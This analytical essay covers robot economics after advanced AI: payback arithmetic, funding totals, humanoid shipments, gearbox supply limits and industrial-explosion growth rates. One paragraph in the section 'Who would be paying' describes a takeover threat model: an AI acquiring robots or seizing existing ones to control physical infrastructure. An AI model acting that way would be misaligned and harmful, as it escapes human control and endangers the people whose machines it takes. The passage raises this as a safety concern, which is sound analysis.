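People who lose office jobs could supply much of the extra physical work. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026), AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so automation pushes people towards physical jobs. If equipment doesn't keep up, more workers share each crane or oven, and each additional worker adds less output. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads.

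If equipment such as cranes were scarcer than workers, money would go into that equipment, which would weaken the case for robots that stand in for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation, which lowers wages by displacing workers, and investment in equipment, which raises them. Robots would also reduce demand for more robots to some extent, because each one adds to the supply of physical labor and so lowers the wage that justified buying it.

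Most displaced people would probably not move quickly into manual work. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) rejects the common view that automation simply pushes people into lower-paid jobs. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the effects on jobs and pay were quite different because the remaining tasks differed. A 55-year-old accountant may also retire rather than learn plastering. Competition from displaced workers should therefore be strongest in jobs that take little training, such as warehouse picking, which are also the jobs robot companies are trying to automate.

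Specialised machines are the other alternative, and VerWey says the best-performing robots are still those built for one task. Construction companies are short of workers. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* reports that construction robotics startups raised about $1.6 billion in the first ten months of 2026, up from $389 million in all of 2025. More than half went to Bedrock Robotics, which develops autonomous construction technology. So a shortage of physical labour can attract a lot of investment without producing a robot that can also do other kinds of work.

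Capable AI might even favour specialised machines. General-purpose robots are attractive partly because their makers can spread the cost of design over many tasks. If AI made design nearly free, a factory could order a machine for one awkward step, though it would still have to pay to have that one machine built.

### When a robot pays for itself

An employer deciding whether to buy a robot can start with this calculation:

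payback time = price ÷ (worker-equivalents × yearly wage − yearly upkeep)

Worker-equivalents are the number of full-time people whose work the robot does. In an invented example, a robot costs $50,000, works at half human speed for 5,000 hours a year, and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year. A person works 2,000 hours a year for $40,000. The robot provides 0.5 × 5,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.25 worker-equivalents, which saves $50,000 a year in wages, or $35,000 after upkeep. It pays for itself in about 1.4 years. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

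| Change | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35,000 | 1.4 years |
| Quarter of human speed | $10,000 | 5 years |
| Full human speed | $85,000 | 7 months |
| Wage of $80,000 | $85,000 | 7 months |
| Wage of $20,000 | $10,000 | 5 years |
| Installation costs as much as the robot | $35,000 | 2.9 years |
| One paid attendant for every four robots | $10,000 | 5 years |

Halving the speed more than triples the payback time, because upkeep stays the same. Doubling the speed has the same effect as doubling the wage, so AI could make robots attractive either by controlling them better or by making manual workers more expensive. Unreliable robots are nearly as bad for the buyer as slow ones. The attendant in the last row costs $20 an hour. If the robots were reliable enough for one attendant to cover 20 of them, the payback time would fall to 1.7 years.

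Forethought does a similar calculation for a $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six people by working day and night at twice the average worker's pace. The robot would pay for itself in five months, or about a year once Forethought allows for the cost of building new factories quickly. No existing robot comes close to this performance.

*AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics estimates its own cost of running Digit, its warehouse humanoid, at $10 to $12 an hour and hopes to cut that to $2 or $3. Agility's investor materials assume that customers rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month, compared with about $30 an hour for a worker. At those prices, a customer breaks even if the robot does as much work each month as a person does in 283 hours. A Digit that matched a person's pace but worked only one ordinary shift would cost the customer $51 an hour. At half a person's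 pace, it would have to work almost 19 hours a day, every day, to break even.

Beer, who writes for an investment firm, gives these figures less weight because Agility is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if they are accurate, a customer might hesitate. The running cost is well below a worker's wage, but the rent is worth paying only if the robot works long hours at a good pace.

### What the contracts commit anyone to

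Headlines about robot orders often give the largest number the buyer might take. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes an agreement signed in November 2026 between the warehouse operator GXO and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. Trials begin in 2027 on jobs such as picking, packing and moving boxes, and the companies will judge each job against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the companies "intend to progress toward" up to 1,000 of them over four years, with the first deployment in North America in late 2027.

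GXO could therefore end up with no Apollos without breaking the agreement. It would also rent the robots rather than buy them, so Apptronik would bear more of the risk that they are slow or break down. Even the full 1,000 would be a small order. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate of just over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, so 1,000 is less than six days of shipments at that rate.

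The agreement is still better evidence than a publicity video, because GXO has used humanoids before and has said it will measure their performance. A Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. GXO still wants trials, which suggests that it doubts humanoids' productivity and safety at scale rather than their ability to carry a box.

Buying a stake in a robot company is a different commitment from putting robots to work. HumanoidMegaHub contrasts two makers of farm equipment. John Deere bought a stake in Apptronik, while AGCO signed a commercial deal to put Digit robots on a factory floor in Kansas in 2027. Deere can profit if Apptronik's value rises, even if no humanoid ever works in a Deere factory, whereas AGCO needs the robots to do the job.

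### How much money has already moved

Venture funding for robotics rose sharply in 2026 by every count, though the counts cover different things. *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), by the venture capital firm F-Prime, covers companies in the United States, Europe and Israel. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later update. *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026) cites the data company PitchBook, while Institutional Investor cites PitchBook's rival Crunchbase. *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) uses the broadest definition, which includes aerospace.

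| Reported by | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | Full year | $20.4 billion | |
| Faisal | Full year, then January to September | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion |
| O'Shei | Full year | $27.6 billion | |
| Institutional Investor | Third quarter | $4.3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| AsiaAI.FYI | First half | | $47.4 billion |

Faisal calls the update's total global, but its figures for 2022 to 2024 match F-Prime's, so it probably leaves out Chinese companies too.

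A few very large deals distort these totals. F-Prime expects $60.7 billion for all of 2026, but $16 billion of that went to Waymo. Without Waymo, funding would still about double. Funding for self-driving vehicles fell from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $0.9 billion in 2025, mostly because companies were still spending money they had already raised. The total for humanoids and robot AI models is a better guide to investment in general-purpose robots, and it tripled from $2.0 billion in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025.

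Venture totals also miss what large companies spend from their own budgets. Tesla is converting car production lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, and according to F-Prime it aims to make a million a year. Meta has opened a robotics research centre across the street. Amazon has built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and runs it on 500 of the million robots it reports having. VerWey notes that OpenAI reportedly reopened its robotics division in early 2025. These projects show that large companies are interested, but not how much they are spending, since a research centre can cost anything from a few million dollars to several billion.

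Chinese state support is also hard to measure from venture totals, because it can come through public funds, local governments or state-owned buyers. HumanoidMegaHub's list of robotics investors includes China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Fund. Leaving China out matters a good deal because it still leads the world in installing industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026).

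AI computing gets far more money than robots do. Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. If they spent $500 billion and moved a tenth of it into robots, that would nearly double the $60.7 billion. But under the complement argument, such a move isn't expected yet. Companies should keep buying computing while it still earns a good return, and shift money to robots only when more thinking starts to add little.

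### Are investors waiting for proof?

State of AI failed to predict the rise in venture funding for humanoid robots, which included more than $1 billion that Figure raised in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* (2025) found record funding for robotics while the rest of the venture market was subdued, so funding didn't rise just because investors had more money to spend.

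It is less clear that the complement argument explains the rise. The best evidence for it is AsiaAI.FYI's claim that investors are leaving software companies because AI has made software easy to copy, and are looking for businesses with a physical product. But investors may instead be funding robots because they expect AI to make them work better. Investment would rise under either explanation, so the totals can't show which is right. Higher pay for manual workers would support the complement argument, since better robots could attract money even if wages didn't rise.

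Employers are more cautious than investors. VerWey reports that installations of new industrial robots fell worldwide from 2023 to 2024, despite labour shortages. O'Shei argues that buyers should look at how much of the time a robot is working, because someone has to deal with each stoppage on a warehouse conveyor, which can wipe out the savings on wages. Investors can profit from a robot company before its robots are useful by selling their shares to someone more optimistic, but a warehouse can't profit this way from an unreliable robot.

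Investors who put money into robotics before it is proven can also pull out quickly. F-Prime lists a series of companies that shut down in 2025, including an autonomous tractor company and a warehouse robotics company. A sudden drop in investment could delay robots by several years, even if the technology kept improving.

### What new money would buy first

Investors can spend money fastest on training data. At the prices for human video given earlier, $1 billion would buy roughly 10 million hours, ten times NVIDIA's collection, and people could start recording within weeks. Bessemer, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, expects expensive data to give well-funded companies an advantage. People who can build the models are also scarce. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI* describes an $8.2 billion deal by the chipmaker AMD for World Labs, which develops models that predict how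 a scene will change. That is more than the total raised in 2025 by all the humanoid and robot-model companies in F-Prime's count.

Better robot hands would take longer because they need wear tests, though extra money would pay for more designs at once. ARIA's £94 million programme is tiny compared with the AMD deal, so shifting even a modest amount of money toward hands could multiply the number of teams working on them.

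Gearboxes have attracted surprisingly little interest, even though Denain and Rivière expect precision reducers to run short before other parts. F-Prime's category for parts, sensors and other supporting technology got only $1.5 billion in 2025. One reason, according to VerWey, is that robot makers all want slightly different parts, so suppliers make small batches at thin margins and have little left to invest. A robot maker could change this by paying for several years' supply in advance. Some established manufacturers are investing anyway. The parts maker Schaeffler is putting €400 million into humanoids while cutting 3,460 jobs.

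Robot factories should generally come last, because a company that builds one before settling on a design may have to rebuild it. But waiting delays production, and a company that is confident about AI may decide to build early and accept a half-empty factory. Tesla seems to be doing this. If its confidence is justified, part of the supply delay in T(robots) will already be over when the software is ready.

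### Who would be paying

Several kinds of investor could drive the shift, and they would stop at different points. Venture investors can fund years of losses but depend on other investors staying optimistic. Firms that buy robots for an AI to run will stop when the payback takes too long, but if the robots are profitable, these firms can keep ordering more even when investors are pessimistic.

Governments don't need a robot to pay for itself. By F-Prime's count, defence robotics funding rose from about $1 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2025, which F-Prime attributes to government demand. A country might also subsidise robots because its workforce is shrinking or a rival has more of them. Forethought expects this competition to become intense, since a country that leads in both AI and robots could gain a decisive military advantage. Governments could therefore keep funding robots after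 commercial buyers had stopped, though much of the money might go into drones.

An AI might also acquire machines for its own ends. Forethought warns that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Such an AI wouldn't need its robots to make money, so it might want one that ran at a loss but could repair a power station without human help. The AI would need funds and a person or company to act as the owner, unless it took over robots that others had bought. Taking over existing robots looks easier, so ordinary commercial purchases could matter for AI safety even when every buyer has harmless intentions.

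### Early signs of a shift

Repeat orders would be the clearest sign that robots had become a good investment. An employer that has rented 50 robots for a year knows what they cost, so an order for 500 more, at full price and with no trial period, would be much stronger evidence than GXO's figure of "up to 1,000".

Humanoid shipments more than doubled from about 16,000 in 2025 to over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, but HumanoidMegaHub reports that theme parks, shops and other public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter. Many of those robots are for display, so growth driven by factories and warehouses would be better evidence that humanoids were replacing labour.

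Wages would help test the complement argument. If pay for electricians and warehouse staff rose faster than pay for office work, physical labour would be getting scarcer, and robots would pay for themselves sooner even if the machines stayed the same. If AI pushed so many people into manual jobs that pay fell, robots would have to become much cheaper or faster to compete.

The shift might show up at suppliers before robots appeared in workplaces. If waits for precision gearboxes grew long, or robot makers paid for them years ahead, it would mean that companies expected to build far more machines than they do now. Technology companies moving part of their computing budgets into robots would be another sign. Another record for venture funding would be weaker evidence, because F-Prime found that rounds of $50 million or more accounted for all the growth of the previous two years, and a few enthusiastic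 investors can produce those on their own.

Job cuts at a single site are a poor guide to a company's total employment. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics centre with more than 90 robots and needed 39 fewer workers there, but the company's total workforce grew by more than 11,000 that year.

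## How fast robot production could grow

Once a capable robot and a program to control it exist, companies still have to build the fleet. The time this takes is the supply delay in the timing formula, and it depends mostly on how many robots the job needs. At the pace of late 2026, the world's factories could make 10,000 humanoids in two months, but a billion would take more than 15,000 years.

### Output by type of robot

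In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

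The humanoid trend is the hardest to extrapolate because a small industry can double easily and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or publicity. If the trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Market researchers expect far fewer. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, which would mean doubling about once a year. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 446,000 for the Chinese market.

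Humanoid shipments in 2026 have nearly kept up with the six-month doubling trend. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which means a doubling time of just under seven months.

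Other counts differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted 22,000 shipments, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's count as nearly 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. All of these counts show real growth, but a difference of a few thousand doesn't mean much.

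Few of these robots are used for physical labor. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 13% of shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection.

### Two new production lines

Tesla and the Chinese company UBTECH have both built factories ahead of demand. By October 2026, Tesla had started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects the line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, and that customers should get their first robots in 2027. Cailian Press reported in July that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and that Tesla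 expected a slow start. Tesla is also building a plant in Texas, where it eventually plans to make 10 million robots a year, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

UBTECH opened its plant in Liuzhou on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 humanoids a year. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. The same line running day and night could in principle make about 52,000 a year. However, Le Fil Robotique notes that UBTECH has so far shown the ten-minute pace only in simulation and during start-up, and that the 10,000 includes wheeled robots.

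Orders seem to limit UBTECH more than factory capacity does. The company delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expects to ship 5,000 of its main industrial model in 2026. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a joint venture that hopes to sell 10,000 by 2030, which is as many as the Liuzhou factory can make in one year. If robots suddenly became much more useful, UBTECH could therefore increase output several times before it needed another building.

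### What happened when demand jumped before

A demand shock for robots is a sudden large rise in the number buyers want. Denain and Rivière looked for earlier demand shocks faced by manufacturers of complicated goods. The table gives the factor by which output multiplied each year before and after each shock, and the last column gives the ratio between the two.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
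| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. To apply it to quadrupeds, convert the doubling time into a yearly multiplier and back:

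yearly multiplier = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Output that doubles every 10 months grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. A shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as arms and drones.

The comparison with wartime production could mislead in either direction. Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but a robot company has no such power. However, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to their buyers than synthetic rubber was, so manufacturers could raise enormous sums. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Drone makers in Ukraine grew from small workshops to more than two million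 drones a year without purpose-built factories, but humanoid robots have many more precision parts.

### Building the factories

The quickest relevant example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory in China to take six to nine months regardless of cost, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes at least two years. Converting a car factory takes six to 10 months. At its Fremont plant, for example, Tesla stopped making two car models in early May and was building robots in the same space by October.

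Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on a planned annual output of roughly 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At the 0.066 implied by UBTECH's plan, the same production would need about 40% more floor space with one shift a day, and much less if the lines ran all night. Both figures come from plans, and the American factory behind the higher one was making only a few hundred robots a year. Finding staff looks manageable, as Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

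Limited floor space also casts doubt on a much higher estimate. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing industry, mainly car plants. Todd reasons that a car can weigh as much as 20 humanoids, so the steel and aluminium in the roughly 90 million vehicles made each year would be enough for a billion robots. But if a humanoid takes up about as much factory space as a car, converting every car plant would produce only about 80 million robots a year. Longer shifts and denser production lines would raise output, but probably not by the factor of 12 needed to reach a billion.

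### The reducer ceiling

Reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, would run out first. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid has six planetary reducers in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

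Each humanoid needs both kinds of gearbox, so the scarcer kind limits production to 500,000 robots a year, not a million. The real limit is lower, because industrial arms and other machines also use these gearboxes. The 500,000 figure was about 30 times humanoid output in 2025, but only eight times the annual rate by the third quarter of 2026. If shipments kept doubling every six months, they would reach 500,000 a year early in 2028. If Optimus used as many planetary reducers as the reference design, Tesla's Fremont line at full speed would need 6 million a year, twice the world's current output.

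Suppliers would then have to expand several other parts too. The table compares the ceilings with a target of 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors, precise joint encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
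| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | Nearly 7 times |
| Ball screws, lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Servo motors | About 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are no obstacle at this scale.

Twenty-fold growth in gearbox production is less daunting than it sounds, because gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are micrometres rather than nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers, located close to the robot makers they serve, are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think that growth of 10 to 30 times is plausible with one. Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse, though many warehouse robots don't need them. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other companies copied it, the number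 of gearboxes per robot could triple.

### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière estimate the yearly rate of production three years after robots become able to do most manual work. They assume this happens at the end of 2027, when output of humanoids has reached about 200,000 a year. That starting point looks reasonable, since it requires output to double only every ten months from the third quarter of 2026.

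| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need a lot to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimate based on the historical cases alone was 10 to 30 million humanoids. Denain and Rivière lowered it because they expected manufacturers to spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for gearboxes.

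Ten million robots a year is a huge industry, but at that rate it would take ten years to make 100 million. That is before any wear out. If production stays level, the fleet can never exceed

yearly production × working life

so robots that lasted five years would level off at 50 million, and the world would never get to 100 million. Doing half of all manual work would take about 1.2 billion robots at today's speeds. Production therefore has to keep growing long after 2030, whether through ordinary investment or because the robots start building one another.

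### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assume throughout that people design, build and run the factories. Forethought drops that assumption and describes an "industrial explosion", rapid growth of physical production in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Today a company that doubles its machines also has to find more workers. If robots do the work, factories can make both the machines and the robots that run them, and this added capacity can be used to increase production further.

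In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI-directed human labour, then "autonomous replicators" (robots and factories that can copy themselves), and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. The second phase matters most here because it could use machines much like today's.

The humanoids at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant load and unload pallets and move materials, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (Cao, 2026). UBTECH advertises the plant as "robots making robots", but final assembly relies on robotic arms, powered lifting aids and rotating workbenches, and automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws per robot. This is ordinary factory automation with some humanoids added, and the parts still come from suppliers that employ people.

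### Two routes to a doubling time of one year

Forethought estimates that robots and factories could double in about a year with current physical technology, and it reaches that figure in two ways. One compares the value of factories with what they produce:

replication time = value of capital ÷ yearly output

American manufacturers own about $5 trillion of buildings, machinery and software and sell about $7 trillion of goods a year. Dividing their capital by their annual output gives about 0.7 years, the time they take to sell goods worth as much as their capital.

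The estimate based on total sales is too short, because total sales count the same steel twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of a finished car. Value added, which leaves out what each firm buys from others, is closer to $3 trillion a year, which gives about 1.7 years. Running factories day and night would shorten this, while counting the mines and power stations they depend on would lengthen it. One year is a fair middle estimate, but the method isn't precise enough to distinguish it from two.

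Forethought's other estimate uses the time its $100,000 humanoid would take to pay for itself, which is about a year including the cost of building factories quickly. That assumes the robot does the work of six people. A robot working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does the work of less than one person, and would take about three years to pay for itself even without that extra cost.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This doesn't mean the number of robots would double every six weeks, since each new one also needs a share of a factory, a steelworks and a power station. And once robots are plentiful, an hour of their work will no longer sell for $30.

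### What input-output tables add

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used a better method to work out how fast the whole system of industries could grow if robots did all the work and industry reinvested everything it could. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

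An invented economy with a single product shows the principle. Suppose that making $1 of output a year uses up 50 cents of materials and worn-out equipment, and requires 70 cents of capital. Then

growth rate = (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71 a year

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1 year

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With hundreds of industries, the calculation also has to find the right mix of output, because extra steel is useless without machine tools to shape it.

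Binder estimates that output could double in about one year, or well under two after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. The calculation assumes no new technology. It supports Forethought's figure more strongly than another estimate based on factory sales would, because it includes the supply chain.

Fast growth in robot production depends on the robots being able to do the work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that hardware isn't the obstacle. The claim about operating machinery is plausible for an AI that capable, though the best general models of late 2026 still can't load a dishwasher reliably. The claim about hardware is too confident for robots that have to run for years without people to repair them.

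Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production and electricity both take several years to double, but robot output rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Under a learning curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Todd uses 20%, the figure for solar energy, from a range of 5% to 40% across industries. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, a $100,000 robot would cost

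$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $11,000

If copying a robot and its factory also takes 20% less effort after each doubling, each doubling is faster than the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64. The table starts with a one-year doubling and shows how much the speed of growth depends on the percentage.

| Saving per doubling | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time after that |
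|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 8 years | 7 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 6 weeks |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 2 days |

At 20%, the doubling times add up to no more than five years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the pattern would make output infinite within five years, so it has to break down at some point. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with living things that copy themselves. One reader of its note objects that doubling could be faster still, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator. Neither argument helps much in estimating the first few years.

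A more practical reason to expect less than the 20% row is that robots and computer chips make up only a small part of the automated economy in Binder's tables. Even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow its growth, and by the same logic, making robots ten times cheaper would barely speed it up. Steelworks, power stations and machine tools would have to improve as well. These are old industries, and one that has already produced 40 years' worth of its current output would take about five years to double that total, even if production doubled every year. So the first few doubling times would probably shorten only a little, unless AI found better methods without first gaining production experience.

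### Repairs, materials, power and permission

Repairs hurt a growing fleet less than a stable one, because most of its robots are new. If production doubles at a steady pace, the share of it that goes to replacing worn-out robots is

2^(−working life ÷ doubling time)

If robots last five years and the fleet doubles every year, about 3% of new robots replace worn-out ones. If they last one year, half do. Durability therefore matters a great deal if robots break down within months of hard use, and fairly little once they last several years. Robots also need repairs, and if people have to do them, the number of technicians limits the size of the fleet.

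Binder thinks a few jobs that only people can do would limit production less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But as Lee argues, the remaining jobs are likely to be scattered and skilled, so the shortage could begin much earlier.

Raw materials are unlikely to stop the early doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even large price rises would have a small effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. However, mines are slow to open, and an economy that doubled every year would constantly need new ones.

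Electricity is a tighter limit, because factories, smelters and data centres would need much more of it than the robots themselves. At 500 watts each, 1.2 billion humanoids working non-stop would draw 600 gigawatts, about a sixth of the world's average electricity production. Binder expects electricity production to take about four years to double and another two to double again, which is slower than the one-year doubling time for a fully automated economy.

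Permission is a bigger constraint on siting factories than land. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would cover about 10 square kilometres, but getting approval for them, and for the power lines and mines that supply them, could take longer than construction. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have an advantage here, and could win the industrial race even after losing the race to build the AI. China already builds factories in less than half the time and makes nearly all the world's humanoids.

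Governments could also ban robots. Binder replies that a country that did so would see its neighbours get rich, and that some country would eventually allow them. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and precision gearboxes, since a country without either couldn't quickly build an automated economy on its own. Local rules could also slow robot production for years without anyone intending to stop it.

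Some people think superintelligent AI could increase robot production faster than any of these estimates suggest. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* expects a billion humanoids a year within about a year of the arrival of such AI, partly because SpaceX has apparently moved about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin. Better management clearly can speed up engineering, but going from 10 million robots a year to a billion means making 100 times as many. The factories would need gearboxes, steel and electricity from thousands of other companies, which would have to speed up too.

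### How the estimates fit together

Epoch's forecast implies faster growth than Forethought's, although it looks more cautious. It has humanoid production rising from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, which means doubling every six to eight months. A small industry can draw on the workers, steel, electricity and old car factories of an economy thousands of times its size. Forethought's doubling time of one year applies to a system that has to reproduce all of these for itself. Production could therefore grow quickly at first, slow down as robot makers use up what the wider economy can supply, and speed up again if robots take over the rest of the supply chain.

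The next table combines the two, assuming that no robots wear out. Humanoid output rises steadily to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. About 7.5 million robots exist by then, and output follows one of three paths from there.

| Fleet | Output stays at 10 million a year | Output doubles every two years | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
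| 1 million | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 10 million | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 100 million | 2040 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 1.2 billion | 2150 | 2041 | 2037 |

The supply delay for a million robots is about two years after the shock, whether or not robots can build robots. For 1.2 billion, it is nine years at best on these assumptions, and more than a century if production never exceeds 10 million a year. Better robots would shorten the longer delays by reducing the number needed. A robot that worked at full human speed would do three times as much work, so 400 million would be enough. If output doubled every year, the world would have them about a year and a half sooner.
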